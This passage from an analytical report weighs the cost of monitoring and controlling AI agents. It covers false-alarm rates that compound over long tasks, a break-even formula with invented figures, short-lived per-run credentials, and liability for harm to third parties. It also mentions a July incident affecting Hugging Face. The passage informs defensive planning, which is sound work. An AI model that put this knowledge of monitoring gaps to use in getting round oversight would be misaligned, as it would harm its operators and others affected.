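False alarms become more likely as tasks get longer. If the check wrongly stops one harmless call in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, 39% of these tasks will stop at least once. An error rate acceptable for short tasks can therefore make a long-running agent frustrating to use. Operators can reduce interruptions by checking only risky calls, but they must then know which calls are risky. Stricter controls can also prevent useful work altogether, as happened in the experiments with CaMeL and safety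 instructions.

A measure is worth its price if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > M.

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a serious incident without the measure and p₁ the chance with it. L is the loss from one incident, and M is the yearly cost of the measure, including staff time, delays and lost work.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on agents. Monitoring them adds $200,000, plus another $300,000 in staff time and lost work. If monitoring cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 5% to 1%, it pays for itself only when an incident would cost more than $12.5 million. These numbers are invented, and real operators will find the probabilities especially hard to estimate because there have been few public incidents.

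It makes sense to apply the formula to each measure separately. Giving every run its own short-lived credential takes some engineering work at the start but costs little afterwards, so it could be worthwhile for a company that can't justify monitoring everything.

The answer also depends on whose losses count, because much of the damage in July fell on Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. If an incident would cost the operator $5 million and its victims $10 million, the monitoring in the example is worthwhile for the operator and victims combined, but not for the operator alone. Legal liability could correct this by making the operator pay for the victims' losses. Evgeny Zaretskov, chief security officer of the software company SOFTSWISS, argues in ITPro that a company remains accountable for what its agents do, because it chose how much authority to give them.
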